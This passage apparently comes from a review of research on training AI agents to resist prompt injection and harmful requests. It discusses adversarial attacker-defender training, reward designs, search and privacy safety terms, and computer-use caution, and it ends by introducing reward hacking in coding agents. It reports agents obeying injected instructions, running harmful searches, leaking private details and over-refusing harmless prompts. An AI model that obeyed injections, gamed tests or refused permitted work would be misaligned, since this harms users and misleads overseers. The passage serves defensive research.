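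Training did not make Qwen3 14B safer against the strongest attacker. This final attacker succeeded in 12% of attempts against the untrained model and 17% against the trained one. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the model's uneven results to its low leak rate at the start.

The gains on unseen attacks are also very small. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma3 12B and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen3 14B, while task success rose by about one percentage point for each. The paper says that ARLAS generalises effectively to AgentDojo, which is a generous description of such small changes. It also reports that the attacks became more diverse during training, but its measure pools the attacks of every attacker so far, so it can rise just because later attackers differ from earlier ones.

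### CoER and the effect of demonstrations

The attacker in CoER can inject text several times during one task. It sees the agent's actions and its own earlier attempts, but not the agent's private reasoning. The tasks come from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Programs check whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the task.

The attacker earns 1 if the attack succeeds, or 0.05 for a well-formed attack that fails. The agent earns 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing safely, and −1 whenever the attack succeeds, even if it also completes the task. This ranks unsafe success well below safe failure, which an equally weighted sum of task and safety rewards would not do.

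Training has three stages. First, the attacker learns to imitate successful attacks written by larger models. The attacker and agent then train together with PPO, and each also trains against earlier versions of the other. The reported agent comes from step 430. Finally, the stored attackers attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the agent learns to imitate 5,760 trajectories in which these models completed the task safely. The results are percentages averaged over three evaluation runs of the same trained models.

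| Training | Task success, no attack | Template attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | Task completed safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 13.1 | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| GRPO, fixed attacks | 78.8 | 6.2 | 39.8 | 36.9 |
| PPO, fixed attacks | 75.6 | 5.0 | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| Joint, newest opponents only | 80.0 | 4.6 | 28.1 | 52.9 |
| Joint, with earlier opponents | 79.2 | 4.4 | 25.8 | 54.8 |
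| Joint, then demonstrations | 80.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 76.2 |

Joint training lowers the success rate of adaptive attacks by about five points more than PPO on fixed attacks does, and most of the remaining drop comes from the demonstrations. In a separate test, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues gave demonstrations to the original model without any reinforcement learning. Adaptive attacks then succeeded 15.0% of the time when the demonstrations contained fixed attacks and 6.0% when they contained attacks by the stored attackers, compared with 25.8% for joint training alone. Giving the demonstrations to the jointly trained agent instead lowered the 6.0% to about 0.3%.

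The demonstrations come from models that already resist these attacks well. The same adaptive attacker succeeds against GLM-5.2 only 0.4% of the time. Much of the final agent's resistance therefore comes from stronger models, as the paper acknowledges.

The poor result for GRPO is limited evidence against the method, because a longer or better-tuned run might have done better. Each GRPO step took seven to eight times as long as a PPO step. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reported the GRPO model from step 50 because the training reward peaked there.

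The attack success rate stays near zero against some new attacks but not others. When the researchers froze the final agent and kept training an attacker against it, the attacker never succeeded more than 0.6% of the time. With eight attempts per case from four stored attackers, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases. But on AgentLAB, a benchmark where GPT-5.4 writes the adaptive attacks, the success rate was still 14.1%. Joint training had already lowered that rate from 37.4% to 15.8%, so the demonstrations reduced it by less than two more percentage points. They may mainly teach the agent to resist attackers like those that helped produce them. The InjecAgent results suggest otherwise, since the demonstrations cut the success rate of its more forceful attacks from 17.4% to 2.0%.

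### AgentSafeEvo's reward

In ARLAS and CoER, the attacker adds text to existing tasks. In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker writes the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs. Its attacks include injections, false information, misleading tool descriptions and openly harmful requests.

The attacker and the agent both start from Qwen3-8B, and a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, judges each trajectory. The safety score is +1 or −1. The utility score is +1 if the agent completes every legitimate part of the request and −1 otherwise. For a request with no legitimate part, a safe refusal earns the +1. The rewards are:

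agent's reward = safety + utility

attacker's reward = −(mean of the agent's rewards over its attempts at the task)

The table compares the agent's reward with those in the two earlier studies, for an ordinary task that contains an injection.

| Outcome | ARLAS | CoER | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task, resists the attack | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Completes the task, obeys the attack | −1 | −1 | 0 |
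| Fails the task, resists the attack | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Fails the task, obeys the attack | −1 | −1 | −2 |

AgentSafeEvo's reward adds task success and safety with equal weight, so an unsafe success gets the same reward as a safe failure. This discourages blanket refusal but allows a lot of risk. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing the task, going ahead has a higher expected reward than stopping safely as long as the chance of obeying an attack is below 80%. Under CoER's reward, that limit is about 55% if the two chances are independent. *CoDeL* (2026), another defence that trains against an evolving attacker, normalises each part of the reward separately before adding them, so their relative weight varies from group to group.

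The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, so the attacker gains as much by spoiling the user's task as by causing harm. Suppose the agent attempts a task eight times, obeys a planted instruction on four attempts and finishes the user's job every time. Its mean reward is 1, so the attacker gets −1. If a confusing task makes the agent give up safely all eight times, the attacker gets 0, a higher reward even though the attack did no harm. The user might never notice a hijacking that leaves their job intact, but it earns the attacker relatively little. The attacker earns the most, +2, when the agent does harm and fails the legitimate work, or when the agent carries out a wholly harmful request.

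This reward can also draw the attacker towards tasks from which the agent learns nothing. If the agent fails in the same way every time, the attacker gets the highest reward, but the agent's advantages are all zero. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore multiply both models' advantages by a weight between 0.5 and 1.5, which is higher for tasks on which the agent's rewards vary more.

The weighting does not always steer the attacker towards useful tasks. For example, two tasks may be written from the same starting idea, with all attempts at the first earning −2 and attempts at the second split evenly between +2 and −2. The attacker's advantages for the first and second tasks are +1 and −1 before weighting, and +0.5 and −1.5 after it. The attacker is still rewarded for the hopeless first task, though less, and is penalised more for the useful second one. In the experiments, weighting both models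 still lowered the unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench from 22.9% to 17.8%. Weighting only the attacker lowered it further, to 14.1%, but reduced success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 36.7% to 29.1%.

### AgentSafeEvo's results

The attacker was first trained on about 20,000 example tasks, half of them harmless. Joint training then lasted 120 steps with a batch size of 64. The attacker generated five tasks from each starting idea, and the agent attempted each task eight times. If the batch size counts starting ideas, that makes about 307,000 trajectories, several times the roughly 56,000 in Loye and colleagues' training run. In the table, a "fixed attacker" kept generating new tasks but was not trained further after its initial training.

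| Measure, % | Untrained | Fixed attacker | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe (lower is better) | 49.1 | 31.0 | 17.8 |
| AgentHarm, harm score (lower is better) | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| AgentDojo, attack success (lower is better) | 22.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| AgentDojo, task success under attack (higher is better) | 53.6 | 61.4 | 66.5 |
| MCP Security Bench, attack success (lower is better) | 60.4 | 38.6 | 31.3 |
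| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (higher is better) | 66.1 | 66.7 | 66.0 |
| ALFWorld (higher is better) | 30.3 | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| ToolHop, questions that need several tools (higher is better) | 21.8 | 39.4 | 48.0 |

MCP Security Bench tests attacks through tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

These benchmarks were not part of the training, so the gains carry over to unseen tasks. But training against an attacker that learns barely improves resistance to injected instructions compared with training against a fixed one. The attack success rates on AgentDojo are 6.2% with the learning attacker and 6.7% with the fixed one. The gap is far larger on AgentHarm, which tests openly malicious requests. The study doesn't report results on the harmless versions of these requests, so the agent may have become too ready to refuse.

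The agent's performance on ordinary tasks did not fall on these benchmarks, and it improved considerably on two of them. The attacker also writes harmless tasks, and the same reward favors hard ones, which may be why the agent got better at planning and combining tools.

On 100 held-out starting ideas, the final attacker still succeeded 49.8% of the time against the final agent, compared with 92.6% against the untrained one. Joint training also raised its success rate on models it never trained against, from 43.7% to 80.7% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% on GPT-5.

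The agent's instructions also forbid it to ask the user for confirmation or clarification, so it could not ask about the log marked "keep" in the file-deletion task.

### Training in a simulated web

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) replaces web pages with a simulation. WebWorld-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, predicts the next page from the current page and the agent's action. The attacker asks for a notice on the page, and WebWorld-14B writes it in the page's style or tones it down if no real page would contain it. This lets the researchers train on any task without building a website for it.

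The agent, Qwen3.5-4B, has up to twelve actions to fill in a form. In the first stage, which has no attacks, a third model writes tasks and is rewarded most for those the agent solves half the time. In the second stage, an attacker makes one injection per attempt. To reward it, the researchers replay attempts that succeeded without an attack, add the injection part-way through, and count how many now fail. This way, the attacker gets no reward for mistakes the agent makes by itself. Each stage has three rounds.

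The agent's reward is +1 if a judge model accepts the result and −1 if it doesn't. A failed attempt under attack earns 0 instead of −1 if the attacker named a target action and the agent avoided it. This is a weak safety term, and the study reports only task completion, not how often the agent does what the attacker wants.

The table gives completion rates in percent. Kimi-K3 is a frontier model that took no part in the training.

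| Agent | Simulated, no attack | Simulated, trained attackers | Simulated, Kimi-K3 | Real browser, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.9 | 48.1 | 23.0 | 25.6 |
| After the first stage | 79.3 | 54.3 | Not reported | 44.4 |
| After the second stage | 81.3 | 57.5 | 30.7 | Not reported |

About two-thirds of the improvement against the trained attackers came in the first stage, before the agent had encountered any injections. A larger untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 57.0% against the same attackers. Much of the apparent resistance to attack may therefore be general skill at filling in forms. An ablation complicates this interpretation, because an agent that skipped the first stage also scored 57.0% under attack, though it did worse without attacks (76.7%).

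Against Kimi-K3, completion rose by 7.7 points, a relative gain of a third. But completion without attacks rose by 6.4 points over the same training, so the attacks still lowered completion by about 51 points, compared with 52 before. The agent now keeps 38% of its unattacked score under attack, up from 31%. The study reports no Kimi-K3 result for the first-stage agent, so the second stage's contribution is unclear.

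The first stage teaches skills that carry over to a browser, where the success rate rose from 25.6% to 44.4%, as measured by a program that checked the submitted forms. The simulation still overstates performance considerably. After the first stage, the agent completed 79.3% of the simulated tasks according to the judge, but only 42.9% of the same attempts succeeded in both the simulation and the browser. The simulation accepts malformed actions that a browser rejects, and it can display values that the agent never entered.

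This test provides no evidence about attacks on real pages. It used no injections and no agents from the second stage, and it displayed the study's own benchmark pages in Chromium rather than live websites. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that all of their results under attack come from one judge inside one simulation.

### Token-by-token feedback instead of a reward

The four joint-training methods mostly give an agent one score for a whole attempt. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too coarse for injections, because an answer can follow the user's request in one sentence and the attacker's in the next. They instead use on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token the trained model writes.

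The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model. The trained model answers a prompt that contains an injection, and the teacher scores the same answer as a reply to the prompt without the injection:

advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(trained model's probability)

Suppose the injection asks for a sentence about winter. The trained model gives the word "winter" a probability of 0.6, while the teacher, which has not seen the injection, gives it 0.001. The advantage, which requires no judge or reward model, is −6.4, so the update strongly discourages the word. For a word that belongs to the real answer, the trained model might give a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.6, for an advantage of +0.18.

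Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 19,000 ordinary text tasks, without tools. They compared distillation against GRPO and Meta-SecAlign, a defence based on direct preference optimisation. SEP is a benchmark of injections in text tasks. PISmith trains a new attacker against each defended model, and an attack counts as successful if any of ten attempts works.

| Measure, % | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | GRPO | Distillation |
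|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks succeed | 99.4 | 28.9 | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| SEP, PISmith attacks succeed | 97.9 | 94.0 | 61.2 | 9.0 |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeed | 26.7 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| AgentDojo, task success without attack | 92.8 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 90.7 |
| Mean of seven utility tests | 88.1 | 88.5 | 83.1 | 88.1 |

Distillation does far better than GRPO against an attacker that adapts to the defence. On AgentDojo, the only test with tools, about 7 of the 949 attacks succeed against GRPO, compared with about 45 against distillation, but GRPO completes fewer ordinary tasks. The study did not run PISmith against agents, so the 9.0% figure applies only to text tasks.

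The comparison also puts GRPO at a disadvantage. Its reward depended only on whether the model followed the injection, not on whether it answered the user's question, so an empty answer would have earned the full reward. Only a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless prompts protected the model's usefulness. GRPO's loss of utility may therefore come from leaving out the task score, which all four joint-training studies include in some form.

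Distillation achieved its result with fixed training attacks, and in CoER, demonstrations with fixed attacks also protected the agent better than joint reinforcement learning did. The breadth of a defence therefore seems to depend on how detailed the feedback is as well as how varied the attacks are. A single reward at the end of an attempt can teach an agent to resist injections, but in both studies adaptive attackers succeeded much more often against agents trained this way than against agents trained at the token level.

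However, distillation works in fewer cases than a safety reward, because it needs a clean version of each prompt to show the right answer, and an openly malicious request has no clean version. It also teaches the model to answer as if the injection were not there, so the user gets no warning. Sha and colleagues instead reward their agents for reporting what a malicious tool tried to do.

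## Adding a safety term to search, privacy and computer-use training

Most of the agents described so far trained on tasks written to test safety, such as malicious requests or web pages with planted instructions. A developer who wants an agent that searches well trains it on ordinary questions with known answers. Training for an ordinary skill may make a model less cautious, so the developer can add a safety term meant to preserve that caution while the agent learns. Penalties for cheating on coding tests follow the same design.

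### How search training affects caution

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, looked for this effect in search agents. They started with Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B, which had already been trained by their developers to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They then trained them to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia or the web. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer matched the known one, and no part of it concerned harm. After this training, they gave the agents harmful instructions, such as a request for steps to launder money. A judge model scored the refusal, the answer and each search query from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

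Search training barely changed the smaller models' refusal scores, which rose from 91.8 to 92.5 for the 7B Qwen model and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. The trained agent often declined and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of money laundering. But a model can score well on refusal and still make unsafe searches. The trained 14B Qwen model had a refusal score of 94.5, while its queries averaged only 22.8 for safety.

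Yang and colleagues then made the agents search before they could refuse. In some tests, the user's prompt told the agent to begin with "I need to search for more information". In others, the researchers wrote the start of the agent's response, including the tag that opens a search query. In their money-laundering example, the original 7B model ran one safe search and stopped, while the trained model ran three harmful searches, each about a different step of the process.

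Search training probably does make queries less safe, since the damage appears in every model Yang and colleagues trained, but the effect is much smaller than their main result suggests. They report that it lowers query safety by up to 68.6% relative to the original models, but that figure measures what the trigger does to a trained model. In the paper's appendix, the trained 7B model's query score falls from 72.3 without the trigger to 22.7 with it, a drop of exactly 68.6%. The trigger also works on models without search training. The original 7B model scored 37.0 under the trigger, and the trained one averaged about 30 over the four triggers that come before any refusal, so search training itself seems to have lowered the score by about seven points. For Llama, the scores are 22.5 and about 18. These models were trained with PPO, and the paper reports larger losses with GRPO.

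### A penalty computed from the model's internal state

To prevent the damage, Yang and colleagues add a penalty that needs no judge model and no harmful training tasks. It uses the model's hidden state, the long list of numbers by which a layer of the network represents a token and its context. Researchers can often find a direction in this space that corresponds to some property of the text. The method has four steps:

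1. Before training, the researchers record the original model's hidden states at the tag that opens a search query. For Qwen, they compare the same harmful requests with and without the trigger. For Llama, they compare harmful requests with harmless ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is the "harmful search" direction.
2. During training, the agent attempts an ordinary question. The researchers cut its text off at the opening search tag, run the text through a frozen copy of the original model, and take the hidden state at the tag.
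3. They scale this hidden state to length one and take its dot product with the direction. The result is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Negative results count as 0.
4. They subtract the penalty from the task reward, and GRPO updates the agent as usual:

reward = task reward − 16 × max(0, hidden state · harmful direction)

Training on harmless questions is enough because a few of them produce searches that point slightly in the penalized direction. This happened with 9.7% of Qwen's training queries and 13.6% of Llama's, and the average dot product was about 0.04. The penalty is 16 times the dot product, so on average it subtracts about 0.64 from the reward of 1 for a correct answer. By step 50 of 200, fewer than 1% of Qwen's queries incurred any penalty.

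The penalty depends on the hidden state at the opening tag. A language model reads from left to right, so this state reflects only the question and the agent's reasoning so far, not the words of the query the penalty is meant to improve. The penalty still affects the query because GRPO applies the reward to every token the agent wrote.

The table compares the original models with models trained for search with the penalty. All scores are under the trigger, and higher is safer.

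| Score | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, search and penalty | Llama-3.2-3B, original | Llama-3.2-3B, search and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 75.3 | 74.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Answer safety | 74.8 | 74.3 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| Query safety | 37.0 | 39.7 | 22.5 | 24.8 |

Training with the penalty leaves the models about as safe as they were before they learned to search, apart from a somewhat lower refusal score for Llama. The method is intended only to preserve that earlier level of safety, which was low. On the judge's scale, 37 lies between "very harmful" and "moderately harmful". Yang and colleagues describe the loss of question-answering accuracy as minimal, but they show accuracy only in graphs, without exact numbers. The penalty adds only 0.3% to the computation.

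The control experiment is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper replaced the harmful direction with a random one, found no improvement in safety, and concluded that the specific direction matters. But the random direction gave a negative dot product for all 30,016 training queries, so the penalty was always zero and the control was the same as training without a penalty. Reversing the random direction would have made every dot product positive and given a real test.

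The direction, as defined in the paper, points from safer searches to harmful ones, so adding it should make queries less safe. But when the researchers added it to the original Qwen model's hidden states, query safety rose from 36.1 to 64.5. They presumably reversed the direction somewhere without mentioning it, so their code is worth checking before repeating the experiment.

Two variants used harmful prompts in training. One added 8,000 of them to the ordinary questions and worked about as well as training on the ordinary questions alone. The other used 32,000 harmful prompts with the penalty but no reward for right answers, and the agent either stopped searching or submitted the placeholder word "query". Each configuration had only one training run. All of the tests used the same kind of trigger that defined the problem, so it is unclear how well the penalty would work against an attacker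 who knew about it.

### Harmful prompts mixed into question answering

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) combine the two designs in *SafeSearch*. They train search agents on 79,168 ordinary question-answer pairs shuffled together with 12,204 harmful prompts from WildTeaming, a collection of requests disguised by role play and similar tricks. About one training task in seven is a safety task.

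They found that safety declined even without a trigger. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time without a search tool, 27.3% with one, and 36.3% after training to search well. More than half of the increase came from the tool alone. All three versions had instructions to support "ANY user instruction". This may have raised all three rates, and may be one reason Yang and colleagues saw so little change in untriggered refusals.

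On ordinary questions, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, with 0.1 deducted for a formatting error. On harmful prompts, a judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scores the final answer and every search query:

reward = 0.5 × (answer score + 0.01 × query score)

A harmful answer scores −1.5. A safe one scores between 1 and 4 depending on how helpful it is, so a bare refusal gets 1 and a useful alternative might get 3. Each safe query adds 1 to the query score and each unsafe one subtracts 3.5, with slightly less weight on later queries. A well-formatted response to a harmful prompt could therefore earn the following rewards:

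| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Refuses without searching or explaining | 0.50 |
| Makes one safe query, then offers a useful alternative | 1.51 |
| Makes one unsafe query, then offers the same alternative | 1.48 |
| Makes one unsafe query, then gives a harmful answer | −0.77 |

The helpfulness score gives the agent a strong reason to do more than refuse. The query score hardly changes the total.

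Zhan and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for 300 steps. The table gives percentages for the 7B model. The Redteaming Resistance Benchmark is another set of harmful requests. The last three rows give accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Measure | Untrained agent | Questions only | SafeSearch | SafeSearch without query score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, harmful answers (lower is better) | 29.1 | 32.4 | 6.7 | 10.2 |
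| StrongREJECT, harmful answers (lower is better) | 27.3 | 36.3 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| WildTeaming, harmful answers (lower is better) | 83.9 | 87.3 | 15.6 | 23.8 |
| TriviaQA (higher is better) | 45.5 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| HotpotQA (higher is better) | 28.1 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 37.7 |
| Bamboogle (higher is better) | 30.7 | 38.7 | 40.8 | 37.3 |

The agent becomes far safer and answers ordinary questions as well as one trained only on questions. The WildTeaming result partly reflects familiarity, since the training prompts came from the same collection, but training did not use the other two sets. The 3B model improved less. Its rate of harmful answers on WildTeaming fell from 88.6% to 48.9%, and its accuracy changed by less than two points on each question set.

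Much of the improvement came with less searching. The agent trained on questions alone searched on 68.6% of the StrongREJECT requests, while the SafeSearch agent searched on 4.9%. External filters were much less effective. Blocking every unsafe query from the ordinary search agent lowered the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 31.1%, because the model could still answer from memory.

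Zhan and colleagues credit the query score with part of the gain in safety. This is possible, but the effect is surprisingly large for a term that changes the reward by about 0.02 per query. Adding the query score also roughly halved how often the agent searched on the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark when training included the helpfulness score (from 41.9% to 21.8%), but doubled it when training did not (from 15.3% to 31.9%). Differences between individual training runs could produce this reversal. The study reports averages over three runs, but it does so even for untrained models, so these are probably repeated evaluations of the same model rather than separate training runs.

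The judge that supplied the reward also graded the results, so Zhan and colleagues regraded the 7B agents with Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human labels more often (94.3% against 89.1%). Under Claude's grading, harmful answers on StrongREJECT still fell from 40.6% to 5.9%, but safe answers no longer showed a gain in helpfulness. Their average helpfulness score on StrongREJECT had risen from 2.24 to 2.62 out of 4 under the training judge, but stayed at 2.04 under Claude. On the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark, Claude's helpfulness scores fell slightly.

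### Paying for the right disclosures

An agent that writes emails or books appointments has to share some of its user's information and withhold the rest. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) bases its training on contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is appropriate if it fits the norms of the situation. For example, a patient's medical history belongs in a message to a doctor, but not in one to a restaurant.

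They had GPT-4 write 729 short tasks and used 590 of them for training. Each task contains a request, such as booking a restaurant for a private event, and a mixture of personal details. Hidden labels mark the details as required (the name, the date, the number of guests) or restricted (finances, medical history). The model reasons about each detail and then writes the message. A program searches the message for keywords from both groups:

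reward = share of required keywords present − share of restricted keywords present

A message in the wrong format gets −1. In the restaurant example, with one keyword per detail, a message with all three required details and nothing else earns 1. Leaving out one required detail lowers the reward to 0.67. Adding the medical history to a complete message lowers it to 0.5. An empty message and a message that includes everything both earn 0.

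These tasks also fall between the two designs. Lan and colleagues wrote them to test privacy, but each is also an ordinary job that the model is rewarded for doing. During training, the model writes a single response and calls no tools. A keyword search also misses some leaks, such as a message that reveals an illness without using any of the listed words.

The table gives results on their own test set, before and after training. All figures are percentages.

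| Model | All required details | No restricted details | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 → 43.7 | 37.5 → 59.4 | 4.7 → 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.1 → 51.6 | 31.2 → 57.8 | 12.5 → 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 → 67.2 | 46.9 → 75.0 | 29.7 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.2 → 64.1 | 51.6 → 78.1 | 37.5 → 50.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3 → 82.8 | 38.8 → 89.1 | 24.5 → 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 79.7 | 38.1 → 62.5 |

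Every model became better at withholding restricted details, and most became better at including the required ones. The test is small. The paper describes 73 test tasks, but nearly all the percentages fit whole numbers out of 64, so one task is worth about 1.6 points. The untrained Mistral and Llama models' scores fit totals of 49 and 42 instead. Lan and colleagues may have left out malformed answers. If so, the before and after figures for these two models cover different tasks.

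PrivacyLens is a harder test, with longer contexts and an agent that has already made several tool calls. Lan and colleagues use it to separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompt that asks the model to reason about each detail. Its adjusted leakage measure counts only helpful responses, with helpfulness graded from 0 to 3 by a second model.

| Model | Adjusted leakage: plain / prompt / prompt and training | Helpfulness: plain / prompt / prompt and training |
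|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 / 46.6 / 29.6 | 1.78 / 1.17 / 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4 / 45.7 / 33.9 | 1.99 / 2.13 / 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.9 / 31.5 / 29.4 | 1.05 / 1.29 / 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.2 / 44.4 / 34.4 | 2.37 / 2.27 / 2.30 |

For three of the four models, training reduced leakage more than the prompt did, and helpfulness stayed at or near its original level. This is fairly strong evidence of transfer, since the 590 training tasks were much simpler than the test. The exception was Llama, which was rarely helpful to begin with and whose leakage over all responses was 18.2% before training and 18.5% after. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a frontier model at the time, reached an adjusted leakage of 25.4% with the prompt alone, lower than any of the trained models.

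Over all responses, Qwen2.5-7B's leakage fell from 50.3% to 33.7%. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the same model's leakage fell from 32% to 26%. The starting rates are so different that the two studies must have run the benchmark differently, and their results do not show which method works better.

Lan and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with different weights on the two halves of the reward, and a sixteenfold change in relative weight moved leakage by only about six percentage points. When restricted details counted a quarter as much as required ones, leakage was 38.5% and helpfulness was 2.12. When they counted four times as much, leakage was 32.3% and helpfulness was 2.01.

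*PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter reward than Lan and colleagues do. A helpful message gets a positive reward if it leaks nothing, but any leak makes the reward negative, however helpful the message is. Under Lan and colleagues' formula, a complete message that reveals half of the restricted details still gets 0.5. When two messages leak equally, *PrivAct* gives the more helpful one a lower score, because Cheng and colleagues want to discourage the agent from leaking information to be more helpful.

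PrivAct uses this reward to rank drafts for direct preference optimisation, rather than for reinforcement learning on new attempts. Three agents in a chain write, check and refine a message, and the rewards of the final messages determine which earlier drafts count as better or worse. Each agent then trains on pairs of these drafts. Cheng and colleagues report that this reduces leakage by up to 12.32%, with comparable helpfulness, in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They train on PrivacyLens, so their result on that benchmark is weaker evidence of transfer than Lan and colleagues' result. They also test the trained models on a second privacy benchmark, ConfAIde.

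### Safe demonstrations before reinforcement learning

A computer-use agent operates a desktop through screenshots, mouse movements and key presses. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains one with a reinforcement-learning reward that has no safety term. The agent learns caution earlier, through supervised training on demonstrations. The experiment therefore tests whether ordinary reinforcement learning destroys that caution.

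Kang and colleagues, who work mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, first generated desktop tasks along with programs that check the final state. They then added a hazard to some of the tasks without changing the goal. The hazards are deceptive pop-ups, planted text, imitation websites, stray login details and notes with malicious instructions. In the website tasks, the agent starts on a copy of the official site and has to type the real address to finish safely. A detector checks for forbidden actions after every step, so entering a password on the fake site counts as a violation even if the agent later moves to the real one.

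A larger model, Qwen3.7-Plus, attempted the ordinary tasks to produce demonstrations. The final set has 2,740 trajectories in three groups:

- 2,199 in which the agent completes an ordinary task
- 460 in which the agent recognises a hazard, avoids it and completes the task
- 81 in which the agent refuses, because the request is harmful or no safe way to finish exists

Qwen3.5-9B imitated these demonstrations for three epochs, then trained with GRPO on 961 ordinary tasks for at most 100 updates of 32 trajectories each. The table shows results on OSWorld, which has 361 desktop tasks, and OS-BLIND, which has 300 tasks where a harmless-looking instruction can lead to harm. "Harm avoided" is the percentage of OS-BLIND tasks that do not end in harm.

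| Training | OSWorld, task success | OS-BLIND, harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary demonstrations | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary and hazard demonstrations | 53.2 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary demonstrations and refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| All three groups | 49.7 | 66.3 |
| All three groups, then GRPO | 54.2 | 64.3 |

Reinforcement learning for task completion removed very little of the agent's caution. The share of tasks in which it avoided harm fell by two percentage points, or six tasks out of 300, while task success rose by more than four points. But the run was short and its tasks contained no hazards, so the agent had few chances to earn a reward by being careless. A longer run, or one with tasks that can be finished faster by being careless, could remove more of the caution.

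The 81 refusals account for nearly all of the gain in safety. Without them, the agent avoided harm in 13.0% of cases instead of 66.3%. The hazard demonstrations seem to help the agent stay useful. When Kang and colleagues replaced them with more refusals, the agent avoided harm about as often (66.7%), but its task success fell from 49.7% to 43.2%.

These figures do not show how often the agent completed tasks safely. The final agent reached the harmful outcome in 35.7% of OS-BLIND tasks, compared with 95% for the untrained model. The other 64.3% includes tasks that it finished safely, refused or failed, and the benchmark does not separate them, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Incompetence is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the trained agent is more capable than the untrained model. Given how much depends on the refusals, most of the avoided harm probably comes from the agent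 stopping. Kang and colleagues could have measured safe completion directly by using the detectors in their own hazard tasks on a held-out set, but they report results only on the two benchmarks.

### What safety cost each skill

Comparing an agent trained with a safety term to a similar agent trained without it shows how much the term reduces task performance. The table shows the closest available comparison in each study. Lan and colleagues included a privacy penalty in every version of their training, so the table compares a weak penalty with the standard one.

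| Skill | Comparison | Safety | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Zhan and colleagues, 7B | Questions only → with safety reward | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT: 36.3% → 3.3% | HotpotQA accuracy: 38.3% → 39.8% |
| Privacy, Lan and colleagues, 7B | Penalty weight 0.25 → 1 | Leakage on PrivacyLens: 38.5% → 33.7% | Helpfulness out of 3: 2.12 → 2.08 |
| Computer use, Kang and colleagues, 9B | Ordinary demonstrations → all three groups | Harmful outcomes on OS-BLIND: 93.3% → 33.7% | OSWorld success: 49.0% → 49.7% |

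Yang and colleagues' penalty is missing because they print no accuracy figures, though by their account it also cost little.

Adding the safety term barely lowered the agents' scores on these skill tests. Some of the agents trained on tasks written to test safety lost far more skill, as Sha and colleagues' models did in function calling. Much of the difference is probably because the agents in this section kept practising the skill that the researchers then tested. The skill tests also include few tasks where caution conflicts with usefulness. Trivia questions like those in HotpotQA almost never look dangerous, so an agent can become much quicker to refuse without scoring lower on them.

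A safety term is more likely to reduce helpfulness on harmless requests that sound harmful, and only Zhan and colleagues tested those. On 300 such prompts from OR-Bench, the 7B agent trained on questions alone refused 1.0%, and the SafeSearch agent refused 12.1%. When the reward left out the helpfulness score, the agent refused 27.3%.

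## Penalising cheating in coding training

Developers usually reward a coding agent for passing tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list, and the only visible test checks that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A function that returns 1, 2, 3 for every list passes the test and earns the full reward, although it can't sort anything. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward through a flaw like this without doing the intended task.

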